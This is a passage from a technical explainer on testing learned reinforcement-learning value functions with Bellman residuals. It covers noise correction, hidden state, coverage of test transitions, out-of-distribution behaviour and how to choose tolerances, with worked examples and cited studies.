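| 0, 1, −1 (correct) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The wrong function has half the mean squared TD error of the correct one because its values for A and B are closer together. A training method that minimises squared TD errors would therefore select the wrong function over the correct one. Training against a delayed copy avoids this bias because the targets and their variance are the same for every candidate. In a test, however, each function's targets are computed from its own values, so Zitovsky and colleagues consider the mean squared TD error a poor basis for ranking functions in noisy environments.

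### Drawing more than one next state

A simulator that can return to a recorded state can draw another next state for the same action. Each draw gives a TD error equal to the residual plus its own noise:

(residual + noise₁) × (residual + noise₂) = residual² + residual × noise₁ + residual × noise₂ + noise₁ × noise₂.

If the draws are independent, the last three terms average zero, so the average product is the squared residual. For the robot's inflated value of 9, the four equally likely products are 4, 8, 8 and 16, which average 9. For the correct value of 6, the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average zero.

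The two draws can easily fail to be independent. If the simulator restores its random number generator together with the state, both draws are identical, and the product is just the squared TD error. If the policy is random, the program also has to sample a new next action for each draw, unless it averages over the actions.

A single product can be negative and is too noisy to judge one transition. With the normal noise from the earlier example, the products for the true Q-function have a standard deviation of 1. Their average over 10,000 transitions has a standard error of 0.01, so the test can detect a root mean square residual of about 0.14, but it doesn't show which transitions contribute to it.

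To estimate the residual of an individual transition, the evaluator can average the TD errors of many draws from the same state and action. Averaging divides the standard deviation of the noise by the square root of the number of draws, so a hundred draws reduce it from 1 to 0.1, which is still as large as the tolerance in the example. Ten thousand draws reduce it to 0.01, but a log of 10,000 transitions then requires 100 million simulated steps. The method isn't available for systems without a realistic simulator. A hospital, for example, can't return a patient to an earlier condition. In small tasks, repeated visits to the same state and action can replace the simulated draws, but they are rare when the state contains continuous measurements.

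### Fitting a second function to the targets

Without a simulator, the evaluator can estimate the backup from similar transitions. In Supervised Bellman Validation, Zitovsky and colleagues train a second function to predict the sampled backup from the state and action. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the average of the sampled backups for that state and action, which is the backup itself. The method then subtracts the trained function's prediction from the Q-value on held-out transitions. This gives a separate estimate of the residual for each transition, so the evaluator can still compute the satisfied fraction, the mean and the maximum.

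The difficulty is that the regression's own error enters each estimate:

estimated residual = residual + (backup − predicted backup).

If the regression's predictions are 0.3 too low on every transition, the true Q-function appears to have a residual of 0.3 everywhere. The regression can also hide a residual if its errors match the Q-network's. Zitovsky and colleagues therefore choose the regression's design separately from the Q-network's, based on its prediction error on held-out data.

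In one of their experiments, they fitted four network designs to the sampled backups of the same Q-function for the Atari game Seaquest. The standard DQN design had a held-out mean squared error of 0.097, and the best design had 0.065. Both errors include the same variance in the sampled backups, so the difference of 0.032 must come from the standard network's worse predictions. Its root mean square prediction error was therefore at least 0.18, and an evaluator who used it could not reliably resolve residuals much smaller than that.

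They also tested whether the regression needs its own data. Reusing the Q-function's training transitions can bias the predicted backup, but splitting the data leaves fewer transitions for each task. In their comparison, the regression had a lower held-out error with the full training set than with an independent set half its size.

The method requires a new regression for each Q-function. This took under ten minutes on the smaller tasks, but almost a week per Atari dataset on six high-end graphics processors, with up to 100 Q-functions per dataset. The mean squared TD error takes almost no time to compute. It is also likely to be the better choice in a deterministic environment, because it has no bias there and no regression error.

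Two checks can reveal a poor regression. Its held-out squared error should not exceed the mean squared TD error, because a good prediction leaves only the variance, while the mean squared TD error also includes the squared residual. The estimated mean squared residual should not exceed the mean squared TD error either. Passing both checks doesn't prove that the regression is accurate.

Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, use a second function differently. They wanted to learn from a single recorded trajectory, without a simulator that could supply second draws. Their correction subtracts the second function's mean squared error in predicting the sampled backups from the mean squared TD error. The variance is in both quantities and cancels, which leaves

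corrected figure = mean squared residual − mean squared prediction error.

On held-out data, an imperfect regression therefore makes the corrected figure too low on average, and the figure can be negative. If the evaluator computes the figure on the data used to fit the regression, overfitting can raise it instead, because the second function has learned some of the noise. The correction yields only an average, so it doesn't help with the satisfied fraction or the maximum.

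### Multiplying the errors of different transitions

Feng and colleagues avoid both the simulator and the second function. They multiply the TD errors of two different transitions and weight the product by a kernel K, a measure of how similar the two states are. The kernel loss is the average over all pairs:

kernel loss = average of K(sᵢ, sⱼ) × TD errorᵢ × TD errorⱼ.

If the transitions are independent, so is their noise, and the expected product is the product of the two residuals. With a kernel of 1 for identical states and 0 for all others, the method reduces to double sampling from repeated visits. A smoother kernel also uses pairs of nearby states. For a Q-function, the kernel has to compare actions as well as states.

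Pairing a transition with itself reintroduces the squared TD error, so an unbiased estimate has to leave these pairs out. Feng and colleagues found that keeping them worked better in training, where lower variance can justify a small bias. A log of 10,000 transitions has about 50 million distinct pairs, but a random sample of them may be enough.

With a suitable kernel and test states that cover the whole state space, the expected kernel loss is zero only for the true value function. Feng and colleagues suggest that this property could support a statistical test of whether a function is exactly correct, but they leave the test to future work. A learned network is almost never exactly correct, so an evaluator usually needs to know how large the residual is. The kernel loss is hard to use for this because it is not in reward units, so the tolerance doesn't apply to it. Common kernels also give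 more weight to residuals that vary smoothly across states, so positive and negative residuals at neighbouring states largely cancel, and a large residual in one small region may contribute very little.

### When the recorded features hide the state

So far the recorded state has contained everything that affects the next step. Many logs contain only features, such as a camera image or a set of test results, and several underlying states can have the same features. Sutton and Barto (2018) argue in chapter 11 of *Reinforcement Learning* that no amount of such data can determine the mean squared residual. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026) summarise the proof in *Commit to the Bit*, which uses environments that produce the same features and rewards with the same probabilities but have different residuals.

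Suppose, for example, that a sensor always shows the same reading and that each reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability, regardless of earlier rewards. The environment might have a single state with a random reward, or it might have two hidden states, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one that always gives 2, with a coin toss deciding the next state. With γ = 0.8, a value function learned from the readings assigns a value of 5.

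In the single-state environment the backup is 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5, so the residual is zero. With two hidden states the backup is 4 in one state and 6 in the other, so the residuals are +1 and −1 and their mean square is 1. The two environments produce identical logs, so we can't tell from the logs whether the mean squared residual is 0 or 1. In other examples the function that minimises the mean squared residual also depends on the hidden difference, so we can't identify it from data either.

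Eberhard and colleagues propose a related quantity, the Bellman risk, which can be determined from data. The Bellman risk replaces the backup for each underlying state with the average backup over all states with the same features. In the sensor example, this average is 5 in both environments, so the Bellman risk is zero in both. They prove that environments with the same distribution of data have the same Bellman risk if the distribution of underlying states converges over time.

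They also give an example in which the Bellman risk is more useful than the residual. An agent can end the episode at once for a reward of 1, or enter a corridor of k states that all look the same. Each step into or along the corridor gives a reward of −1, and leaving at the far end gives k. Walking through earns 0 in total, so ending at once is better. The table shows values for k = 10 under the policy that always walks through, without discounting. In each row, the value at the start is 1 less than the corridor's value.

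| Value given to the corridor | Mean squared residual | Bellman risk | Choice at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.74 | Enter (wrong) |
| 5.5 | 2.66 | 0.18 | Enter (wrong) |
| 1 | 8.18 | 0 | End at once (right) |

Only the value with the largest mean squared residual leads to the right choice, and it is also the true value at the corridor's entrance. Eberhard and colleagues prove that minimising the Bellman risk gives this entrance value if the agent always enters a group of identical-looking states with the same probabilities. Their result doesn't make the original residual identifiable, so Sutton and Barto's argument still holds.

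The Bellman risk also depends on the policy that collected the data, because a different policy may encounter the hidden states in different proportions. Random next steps still add variance to its estimate, and the methods for reducing this variance no longer all estimate the same quantity. A regression on the features estimates the Bellman risk because it predicts the average backup, whereas a simulator that restores the full underlying state estimates the residual. In the environment with two hidden states, the regression would predict 5, giving an estimated error of zero, while every draw from the state whose reward is 0 would give a TD error of +1.

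A Bellman risk of zero doesn't guarantee accurate values, as an example from Pardo and colleagues shows. An agent moves on a grid where each move costs 1, the better of two goals earns 50 and every episode ends after at most three steps. The agent knows its position but not the remaining time. With γ = 0.99, moving towards the better goal from two cells away is worth 47.5 if at least two steps remain and −1 if only one remains. The agent learns a weighted average of these two values, about 31.3, which is wrong in both cases even though the TD errors average zero.

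An evaluator can detect this kind of problem by grouping the signed TD errors by a variable that is in the log but not in the function's input. On the grid, the average TD error is about −16 when at least two steps remain and +32 when only one remains.

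## Choosing the transitions to test on

A Bellman residual describes only one state and action, so the satisfied fraction, the mean and the sampled maximum depend on which transitions the evaluator tests. The same value function can look consistent on one test set and inconsistent on another. Four kinds of test set are common.

| Test set | What the evaluator can learn from it | What it leaves open |
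|---|---|---|
| Held-out transitions from the training source | Whether the function fits new data from that source as well as it fits the training data | States and actions that the source rarely or never produced |
| Fresh trajectories of the evaluated policy | Whether the function is consistent where the policy goes | Situations that the policy reaches only in rare runs |
| Off-policy logs | Whether the function is consistent on states and actions that another policy chose | The actions that the evaluated policy would have chosen instead |
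| Out-of-distribution trajectories | How the function behaves where training data were scarce or absent | All other unfamiliar situations |

Fresh trajectories from the evaluated policy have the closest link to the value error, because that error is the discounted sum of expected residuals along the policy's path. They should begin in the start states that the policy will meet in use, although they will seldom pass near a hazard unless the evaluator deliberately starts some of them there. Collecting them requires running the policy. In a hospital or on a public road, the policy may have to pass the test before anyone is allowed to run it, so evaluators often have to use existing logs.

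### Splitting a log by trajectory

An evaluator with a single log has to set part of it aside before training. If the evaluator draws the held-out transitions at random, a small residual on them is weak evidence that the residual will be small on a new trajectory, because the network has usually trained on neighbouring transitions. Successive transitions share a state, since the next state of step 10 is the starting state of step 11. If 80% of the transitions go into training, a held-out transition from the middle of a trajectory has both neighbours in the training set with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and at least one with probability 96%. A robot that records 50 steps a second hardly moves between steps, so these neighbours are near copies of the held-out transition.

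The leak is more direct if training uses returns or multi-step backups. Monte Carlo regression, for example, fits the value at step 10 to the discounted rewards of all later steps, including those from any held-out transitions.

The evaluator should assign each trajectory as a whole to either training or testing. From a log of 100 trajectories, the evaluator might hold out 20. Trajectories with a common source, such as repeated admissions of one patient, should stay together. Keeping trajectories whole also preserves the order of the residuals, so the evaluator can check whether they keep the same sign from step to step and compare values many steps apart.

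Fujimoto and colleagues instead ran the collecting policy again. For each test set, they gathered 50,000 new transitions and drew 1,000 of them at random. Collecting new transitions avoids the overlap with the training data, but drawing them at random loses the order of the steps.

Either approach gives a fair estimate of the residuals on further data from the same source, but neither adds states or actions that the source doesn't produce.

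### One missing transition

Suppose that a policy moves from state A to state B, that B leads back to itself, and that every reward is 0. All true values are then 0. The log contains only the step from A to B. Fujimoto and colleagues use a two-state example of this kind to show that a function can satisfy the Bellman equation on the whole log while its value error is as large as one likes. For any number C, set

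Q(A) = C and Q(B) = C/γ.

The residual of the logged transition is C − γ × C/γ = 0, but the value error at A is C. With γ = 0.99 and C = 100, the learned value of B is about 101. Raising C to 1,000,000 raises the error at A to 1,000,000, but the satisfied fraction is still 100%, and the mean residual and the sampled maximum are zero.

The missing step from B back to itself would expose the error. Its residual is C/γ − C, or about 1 for C = 100. This residual recurs at every later step, and the discounted sum of these residuals is the value error of 100 at A.

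Conversely, the value at A can be correct while the logged residual is C, as happens when Q(A) = 0 and Q(B) = −C/γ.

The argument extends to any log that lacks a state–action pair the policy can reach from a logged one. If we add some error to the values of all the missing pairs, we can still solve the Bellman equation for the logged pairs when γ is below 1. The solution carries part of the error back to every logged pair from which the policy can reach a missing one. In a deterministic environment, a pair n steps before a missing pair receives γⁿ times the missing pair's error, or 90% of it when γ = 0.99 and n = 10. The error can have any size, so infinitely many wrong functions satisfy the equation on the log. Held-out data from the same source can't rule them out if the source never produces the missing pairs.

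A neural network can't set each of its values independently, so it may not be able to represent these solutions exactly. But such gaps are very common. The backup for a transition in an off-policy log uses the value of the action that the evaluated policy would take in the next state. If actions are continuous, the log almost never contains that exact action. Nearly every transition is then like the step from A to B, because the test compares the value of a logged action with a value that isn't tested on any transition in the log.

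### Training on data from noisier policies

Fujimoto and colleagues measured the practical effect of such gaps in 2022. They used the same five simulated bodies and expert policies as in their main experiment, but let noisier versions of each expert collect the million training transitions. At noise level 0.3, for example, the collecting policy took a uniformly random action 30% of the time and otherwise added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the expert's action, on a scale from −1 to 1. The value functions still had to estimate the returns of the expert without noise.

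The table gives some of the results, with the value error again as a fraction of the task's average true value.

| Task and noise level | Mean squared residual, residual minimisation | Value error, residual minimisation | Mean squared residual, fitted Q-evaluation | Value error, fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, no noise | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
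| Humanoid, 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |
| Hopper, 0.4 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 214.92 | 0.40 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

On Humanoid, a noise level of 0.1 halved the mean squared residual of residual minimisation but raised its value error from 6% to 69%. At a noise level of 0.5, fitted Q-evaluation had nearly 7,000 times the mean squared residual of residual minimisation but less than a sixth of its value error. Fitted Q-evaluation had the lower value error in all 25 combinations of task and noise level, but it diverged in several HalfCheetah runs at noise levels 0.1 and 0.2, which the researchers left out of the averages.

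Residual minimisation can shrink a residual by changing the value of the untested next action, as in the example with A and B. A fitted Q-evaluation update can't do this, so its accuracy depends on how well the network generalises to that action. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that an exact update reduces the largest value error on the data if that error is larger than γ times the largest expected error of the next values.

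Residual minimisation also tended to give values closer to those of the policy that collected the data than to those of the expert. On the noisiest datasets, it converged to the same value when the target was a weaker policy, which suggests that the target policy had little influence on those results.

According to the paper's description of its method, these errors come from separately collected test transitions, but according to the captions in an appendix, they come from the training data. The choice of transitions can matter a great deal. In another of the paper's comparisons, the correlation between mean residual and mean value error for the residual-minimised functions was at least 0.74 on the expert's transitions, but between −0.83 and −0.46 on held-out transitions from the policy with noise level 0.1. Choosing the function with the smallest mean residual would therefore tend to select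 an accurate one on the expert's transitions and an inaccurate one on those from the slightly noisy policy.

These experiments used small networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, so the gaps may be larger or smaller with current networks. The proof about missing transitions doesn't depend on the network.

### When a small residual carries over

An off-policy log is still useful if it covers everything the evaluated policy does, even in different proportions. The density ratio of a state–action pair is its share of the evaluated policy's steps divided by its share of the log. If no ratio exceeds C, the mean residual on the policy's steps is at most C times the mean residual on the log.

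For example, the can-collecting robot's best policy spends 80% of its steps searching on a high battery and 20% recharging. Suppose that a log contains 8% and 2% of these steps, and that the robot is waiting on a low battery in the other 90%. Both ratios are then 10. If the residual is zero for waiting and 0.3 for the other two actions, the mean residual is 0.03 on the log and 0.3 under the best policy, which is exactly the limit. At γ = 0.8, the policy's mean value error could be as large as 0.3/(1 − 0.8) = 1.5. (Theoretical papers often start from the root mean square residual on the log, in which case the factor is √C instead of C.)

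The ratio describes the process that produced the log, not the finite sample. A pair that makes up one in a million steps has a finite ratio, but a log of 10,000 transitions will probably not contain it. If the process never produces a pair that the policy uses, C is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

In *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2017) tested how this mismatch affects training. They generated 100 random decision processes, each with 30 states and four actions, and compared two ways of searching for a policy at γ = 0.99. Return maximisation searched for the policy with the highest expected return, and residual minimisation searched for the policy whose true values came closest to satisfying the best-policy equation. They trained both on a mixture of the start state and the states an optimal policy visits, and changed the mixture to vary the largest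 density ratio from 1 to 25.

At a ratio of 1, the two methods did equally well. As the ratio increased, return maximisation did as well as before, but residual minimisation produced much worse policies, until they were no better than the initial one. Residual minimisation still reached lower residuals throughout.

Geist and colleagues calculated the gradients exactly, so sampling noise can't explain the decline. But they computed residuals for the true values of changing policies, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a test of a fixed, learned Q-function would deteriorate. Their bound also shows a difficulty with the best-policy equation. The relevant ratio compares the training data with the visits of an optimal policy, which the evaluator usually doesn't know.

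A situation that the policy hardly ever enters can make the largest density ratio high. An inequality in Ariq and Ahmad (2026), *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, a study of learned simulators, avoids this problem. The means of a quantity under two distributions differ by at most the range of the quantity times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of situations. If this distance is 0.05 and absolute residuals lie between 0 and 20, the two mean residuals differ by at most 1. If the mean on the log is 0.03, we then know only that the policy's mean is at most 1.03, and even this requires a limit on residuals that nobody has tested.

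### Continuous actions

Both measures are uninformative for a deterministic policy with continuous actions. Such a policy chooses one exact steering angle in each state, and a log collected with normally distributed noise has zero probability of containing that exact angle. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir, 2026) shows that the density ratio is then infinite, however long the log. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, for the same reason.

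They obtain a finite bound by assuming that the residual changes smoothly with the action. Instead of the policy's exact action, they consider a window of actions within a distance σ of it:

mean residual under the policy ≤ √C(σ) × root mean square residual on the log + largest change of the residual within the window.

Here C(σ) is the largest density ratio after spreading each of the policy's actions evenly over its window. A wider window makes C(σ) smaller but allows the residual to change more.

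Suppose that the log contains states in the same proportions as the policy visits them, with actions drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Suppose also that the residual never changes by more than the action does, and that no window extends past the ends of the action range. With a single action dimension, C(σ) is 1/σ. If the root mean square residual on the log is 0.01, the lowest limit on the policy's mean residual is 0.09, given by a window of radius about 0.03. For a robot with six joints, C(σ) is 1/σ⁶ if the distance between two actions is the largest change in any joint. The lowest limit is then about 0.55, or 55 times the root mean square residual on the log.

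Haußmann and colleagues study how training errors affect the final policy, and they prove that this effect depends on the number of action dimensions for every learning method in their setting. Averaging over actions doesn't make up for missing states. In deterministic environments they also have to average over neighbouring states, so their bound weakens as the number of state dimensions grows too.

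### Using the shape of the value function

Density ratios take no account of which functions the training method can produce. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, use a weaker condition that Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021. It compares the residuals themselves:

Bellman-consistent coefficient = largest value of (mean squared residual on the new distribution / mean squared residual on the log),

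where the maximum is over all candidate Q-functions, with the policy held fixed. If the coefficient is 4, the root mean square residual on the new distribution is at most twice that on the log.

The coefficient never exceeds the largest density ratio and can be much smaller. For example, if every candidate equals the true Q-function plus a constant, each candidate's residual is the same at every pair. The coefficient is then 1, even if the policy visits none of the logged states. If the candidates can take any value at any pair, one pair missing from the log makes the coefficient infinite, because some candidate has zero residual on the log and a non-zero residual at that pair.

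Neural networks lie between these extremes. An evaluator can't calculate the coefficient from the log alone, because it also depends on residuals outside the log. Haußmann and colleagues show that if the functions and their backups are all weighted sums of the same fixed features, the log only needs to vary sufficiently in every direction of the feature space. Even a single trajectory can meet this condition.

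### New states, new actions and changed dynamics

Out-of-distribution trajectories may pass through new states, contain new actions or follow changed dynamics, and a residual has a different meaning in each case.

Distance from the training data helps predict the value error at new states and actions. Li and colleagues trained Q-networks on a line from −10 to 10, where an agent moves by at most 1 per step and earns more the closer it gets to 10. Value errors tended to be low for state–action pairs inside or near the convex hull of the training data (the set of all weighted averages of logged pairs). Farther away, the networks extrapolated poorly. The researchers also used an idealised theory of neural networks to derive a limit on how far the value of an unseen pair can differ from that of the nearest logged pair. This limit grows with the distance between the two pairs.

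An evaluator could therefore group out-of-distribution transitions by their distance from the training data and report the residuals for each group. But learned values can be inaccurate even close to the training data. A robot one centimetre past the edge of a table is close to many safe training states, but its correct value is very different from theirs.

A log has no reward or next state for an action that nobody took, so the values of such actions are difficult to test from it. Those values can still enter the backups. Li and colleagues note that evaluating a function outside its data can produce values that are too high, and the maximum in the best-policy equation selects the highest of them. To test these values, the evaluator has to take the actions, preferably in a simulator.

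When the dynamics change, the correct values change too. Suppose the can-collecting robot's battery has aged, so that a search on a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.5 instead of 0.75. Under the cautious policy, the correct value of this search falls from 10 to 8.33. A function that still gives 10 has a backup of 3 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5) = 9 and a residual of +1, although it was exactly right for the old battery. The residual reflects the change in the environment rather than a fault in training. If the function is meant to work with both batteries, the evaluator has to test it on both and compare it with different true values for each.

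A single transition doesn't reveal this change. The TD error is −1 if the battery stays high and +3 if it becomes low, and both outcomes were possible before the change. Only the average TD error differs, rising from 0 to +1. Steps the change doesn't affect, such as waiting on a low battery, have a residual of zero in both environments.

### A confident value in an unfamiliar region

Residuals can be low on an out-of-distribution trajectory even when the network's values there are far from the true values. Suppose that a network outputs 50 for every state and action in an out-of-distribution region where all rewards are 0, and that the policy never leaves the region. The true value is 0, so the value error is 50. At γ = 0.99, the residual is only 50 − 0.99 × 50 = 0.5, because the errors of successive values nearly cancel. With a tolerance of 1, every transition in the region would pass.

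The step into the region is more informative. If the last familiar state has the correct value of 0 and the step gives no reward, its residual is 0 − 0.99 × 50 = −49.5. For a trajectory with this one step and 199 steps inside the region, the satisfied fraction is 99.5% and the mean absolute residual is about 0.7, but the largest sampled absolute residual is 49.5. Out-of-distribution trajectories should therefore start in familiar states, so that the test includes this step.

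This evidence can also disappear if the training data included the step into the region but nothing beyond it. The network may then have learned a value of 49.5 for the last familiar state. In that case, the step has a residual of zero, as in the example with A and B, and the error has spread into the familiar region.

### Inconsistent values as an alarm

Inconsistency between values can still be a useful warning while a robot is working. In *To Err is Robotic*, Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) trained a value function on expert demonstrations to estimate how long the expert would need to finish a task. Each step has a reward of -1 and there is no discounting, so the value is minus the number of steps remaining. During deployment, the program compares the value from k steps ago with the current value minus k. If the earlier value is higher, the robot has made less progress than the function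 predicted, so it withdraws its arm and tries another approach.

For example, a robot in a state with a value of −40 should be in a state with a value of −30 ten steps later. If it drops the object and the value falls to −45, the ten-step backup is −45 − 10 = −55, which is 15 below the earlier estimate. Du and colleagues compare values several steps apart because a mistake may put the robot in an unfamiliar state, whereas the earlier value probably comes from a familiar one. Their network outputs a probability distribution over progress, so the comparison can also allow for uncertainty.

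In one attempt to lift a plastic lime, the alarm went off three times, each time a few frames after the lime slipped from the gripper. Other tests used unfamiliar objects, an invisible obstacle and slippery film on the objects and grippers. On average, the complete method raised success rates by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 50 on a real robot. A version that restarted the robot at regular intervals did worse, which suggests the timing of the alarms helped.

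The reward helps to explain why this check can succeed where the one-step residual in the constant region was so small. When each step has a reward of −1, the value has to rise at every step, so a constant value is inconsistent even without discounting. If the network's output is stuck at one value, the ten-step difference is 10. In the region with zero rewards and a constant value of 50, the difference is 50 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 4.8.

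The alarm misses overestimates of the current state's value. If the robot drops the object but the network outputs −20 for the unfamiliar scene, the ten-step backup is −30, which is higher than the earlier value of −40, so there is no alarm. The alarm also misses a failure when the estimated progress continues at the normal rate, which could happen if the network estimated progress from the arm's position alone. For this reason, Du and colleagues withheld the arm's position from the value function, so that it had to rely on camera images.

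Since the value function estimates only the time to completion, a robot that damages something while making normal progress may not trigger the alarm. Because the alarm usually follows the mistake, it may also come too late if the damage is irreversible. The success rates don't separate missed mistakes from false alarms. To find out how far to trust a silent alarm, an evaluator would need trajectories on which people have marked the mistakes, and would have to count the mistakes the alarm missed and the times it went off without a mistake.

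## Setting a tolerance and counting the transitions within it

To compute the satisfied fraction, an evaluator sets a tolerance and counts the test transitions whose residuals fall within it. Because the tolerance affects the result, the evaluator should base it on the decision the values will be used for, and fix it before looking at the residuals.

### From a decision to a tolerance

Suppose someone uses the values as forecasts and can accept an error of at most τ. The largest value error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest residual, so it stays within τ if no state-action pair has a residual above (1 − γ)τ. For τ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the tolerance for the residual is 0.01.

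A controller that picks the action with the highest learned value chooses correctly as long as the best action ranks first. If every learned value is within E of the true value, the top-ranked action is certain to be the best when it leads by more than 2E. Under the can-collecting robot's best policy, recharging on a low battery is worth 10 and the other two actions are worth 9. To guarantee the right choice with a lead of 1, the value error must stay below 0.5, which at γ = 0.8 requires residuals below 0.1.

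Leads can be very small, because they measure only the return lost by taking one wrong action and acting correctly afterwards. A robot that chooses an action 50 times a second may lose only 0.02 from one wrong choice, which at γ = 0.99 gives a tolerance of 0.0001.

If occasional wrong choices between nearly equal actions do no harm, the evaluator can instead limit the total reward that the controller loses. Suppose no residual in the best-policy equation exceeds R. The controller always takes the action with the highest learned value, so its own fixed-policy equation has the same backups and the same residuals. The learned values are therefore within R/(1 − γ) of both the best policy's true values and the controller's own, so the controller loses at most 2R/(1 − γ).

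| Use of the values | Residual allowed at every state and action | Example at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with an error of at most τ | (1 − γ)τ | 0.01 for τ = 1 |
| Comparison with a fixed limit that is a distance d away | below (1 − γ)d | 0.03 for d = 3 |
| Choice of an action that leads by Δ | below (1 − γ)Δ/2 | 0.0001 for Δ = 0.02 |
| Control with a total loss of at most L | (1 − γ)L/2 | 0.005 for L = 1 |

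A residual above (1 + γ)τ at even one transition proves that some value error exceeds τ. For τ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the evaluator can accept the function if residuals are at most 0.01 everywhere and reject it if any residual is above 1.99. If the largest residual is between those thresholds, it doesn't show whether the function is accurate enough. Judd, Maliar and Maliar (2017) make the same distinction for numerical solutions of economic models, where a small upper bound on the error is sufficient for accuracy and a small lower bound is only necessary.

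Both thresholds apply to the residual itself, so in a random environment the evaluator has to remove the noise from the TD errors first.

### Units and relative tolerances

A tolerance has the same units as the rewards. Santos (1998), in *Accuracy of Numerical Solutions Using the Euler Equation Residuals*, the working-paper version of Santos (2000), shows that changing the units does not affect the accuracy results if the tolerance changes with them. He argues that researchers should first choose the accuracy their question requires and then convert it into a limit on the residuals.

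A relative tolerance, such as 1% of the learned value, removes the units but depends on where the reward scale has its zero. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward at γ = 0.99 raises every value by 100 and leaves the residuals and the differences in value between actions unchanged. A residual of 0.5 on a value of 1 becomes a residual of 0.5 on a value of 101, so the relative residual falls from 50% to about 0.5%, although no decision is safer. Dividing the residual by the tolerance derived above is a better way to remove the units, because the ratio shows how far the residual is from the limit.

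Economists usually test the Euler equation, which concerns decisions rather than values. In a growth model, for example, an economy divides its output between consumption and investment. On an optimal path, the utility lost by consuming slightly less today equals the expected discounted utility of what the extra investment yields. Judd, Maliar and Maliar (2011) divide the expected discounted gain by the loss and subtract 1, so an error of 0.001 means the two differ by 0.1%. They test each solution on 10,000 newly simulated observations, compute the expectations with an accurate integration method and report the mean and the maximum absolute error.

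One of their comparisons shows why they report both the mean and the maximum error. For a model with strong risk aversion, they fitted a linear function either to the next period's capital or to marginal utility. The mean errors were almost the same, about 0.13% for capital and 0.14% for marginal utility, but the maximum errors were 1.7% and 0.16%. At a tolerance of 0.5%, only the marginal utility fit would satisfy the equation on every test observation.

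Santos objects that the size of the actual error depends on the curvature of the utility function and on the discount factor, which unit-free residuals don't account for. If utility is nearly flat around its peak, a decision can be far from the optimum and still have a tiny residual. He proves that the error in the decision rule is of the same order of magnitude as the largest Euler residual. For a growth model with a discount factor of 0.95, he uses three methods to estimate the factor that converts the residual into the error. The last column of the table gives the tolerance implied by each estimate.

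| Basis of the estimate | Decision error per unit of residual | Tolerance for a decision error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | about 36,000 | 0.00000003 |
| Assumption that computed and optimal paths stay close | 58 | 0.00002 |
| Comparison with a more accurate numerical solution | 1.1 to 3.8 | 0.0003 |

The most lenient tolerance is almost 10,000 times the strictest one. Someone evaluating a Q-function has a similar choice between the worst-case factor 1/(1 − γ) and a smaller factor measured on trajectories with known returns. But a measured factor may not hold for another function, since the ratio of value error to residual differed widely between training methods in Fujimoto and colleagues' single-trajectory experiment.

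Peng and Guo (2026), in *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility*, also test the Bellman equation itself by substituting their learned functions into it on newly simulated states. They report errors between 0.0001 and 0.001 for most problems. In a further check, they simulate many next states and see whether the learned value lies within the 95% confidence interval of the simulated backup. Such an interval is a poor substitute for a tolerance because its width depends on the number of states drawn. If the backup's noise has a standard deviation of 1, the interval extends about 0.2 to each side with 100 draws and 0.02 with 10,000, so a residual of 0.1 would usually pass with 100 draws and fail with 10,000.

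When several decisions depend on the same values, the evaluator can plot the satisfied fraction against the tolerance, so each reader can look up the fraction at their own tolerance. The curve reaches 100% at the sampled maximum, and if the tolerance axis is linear, the area between the curve and the 100% line is the mean residual. For the log of 10,000 transitions described at the start, the curve is flat between 0.01 and 20, so the residuals of the ten failures are far larger than any tolerance the evaluator would consider.

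### The size and place of the failures

A single point on this curve gives no limit on the value error. Suppose that the test transitions follow the policy's discounted visits from a start state, so that step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, let 99% of these visits have a residual of at most 0.01 and the rest a residual of at most 10. The value error at the start can then reach

(0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 10) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 11.

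If every visit had satisfied the tolerance, the error could not have exceeded 1. The 1% of visits that failed may all be to a single transition, because at γ = 0.99 the first step of a trajectory accounts for exactly 1% of the discounted visits.

Most evaluators count every recorded transition equally, but the position of the failures also matters. The next table assumes a deterministic trajectory of 1,000 transitions in which ten consecutive transitions fail with residuals of the same size and sign, so the satisfied fraction is 99% in every case. It shows how much the ten failures add to the value error at the start of the trajectory.

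| Position of the ten failures, γ = 0.99 | Residual 0.02 | Residual 10 | Residual 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten steps | 0.19 | 96 | 9,562 |
| From step 100 | 0.07 | 35 | 3,500 |
| From step 500 | 0.001 | 0.63 | 63 |
| Last ten steps | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.46 |

Late failures are harmless only if the value is used just at the start. If the controller also uses the values at step 500 to choose its actions there, ten failures from that step onwards produce a value error of 96 at that step. For economic models, Reiter (2000), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Numerical Solutions to Dynamic Optimization Problems*, accounts for where errors occur along a path by using the Euler residuals along simulated paths to bound the loss from a given starting point.

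The satisfied fraction can also rise without any improvement in the value function. If a log of 1,000 transitions contains ten failures and the robot then stands idle for another 9,000 steps that are easy to predict, the fraction rises from 99% to 99.9%, although there are still ten failures. An evaluator should therefore list each failure with its residual, time step and state, and check whether the failures belong to the same few situations.

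### When the equation is either satisfied or not

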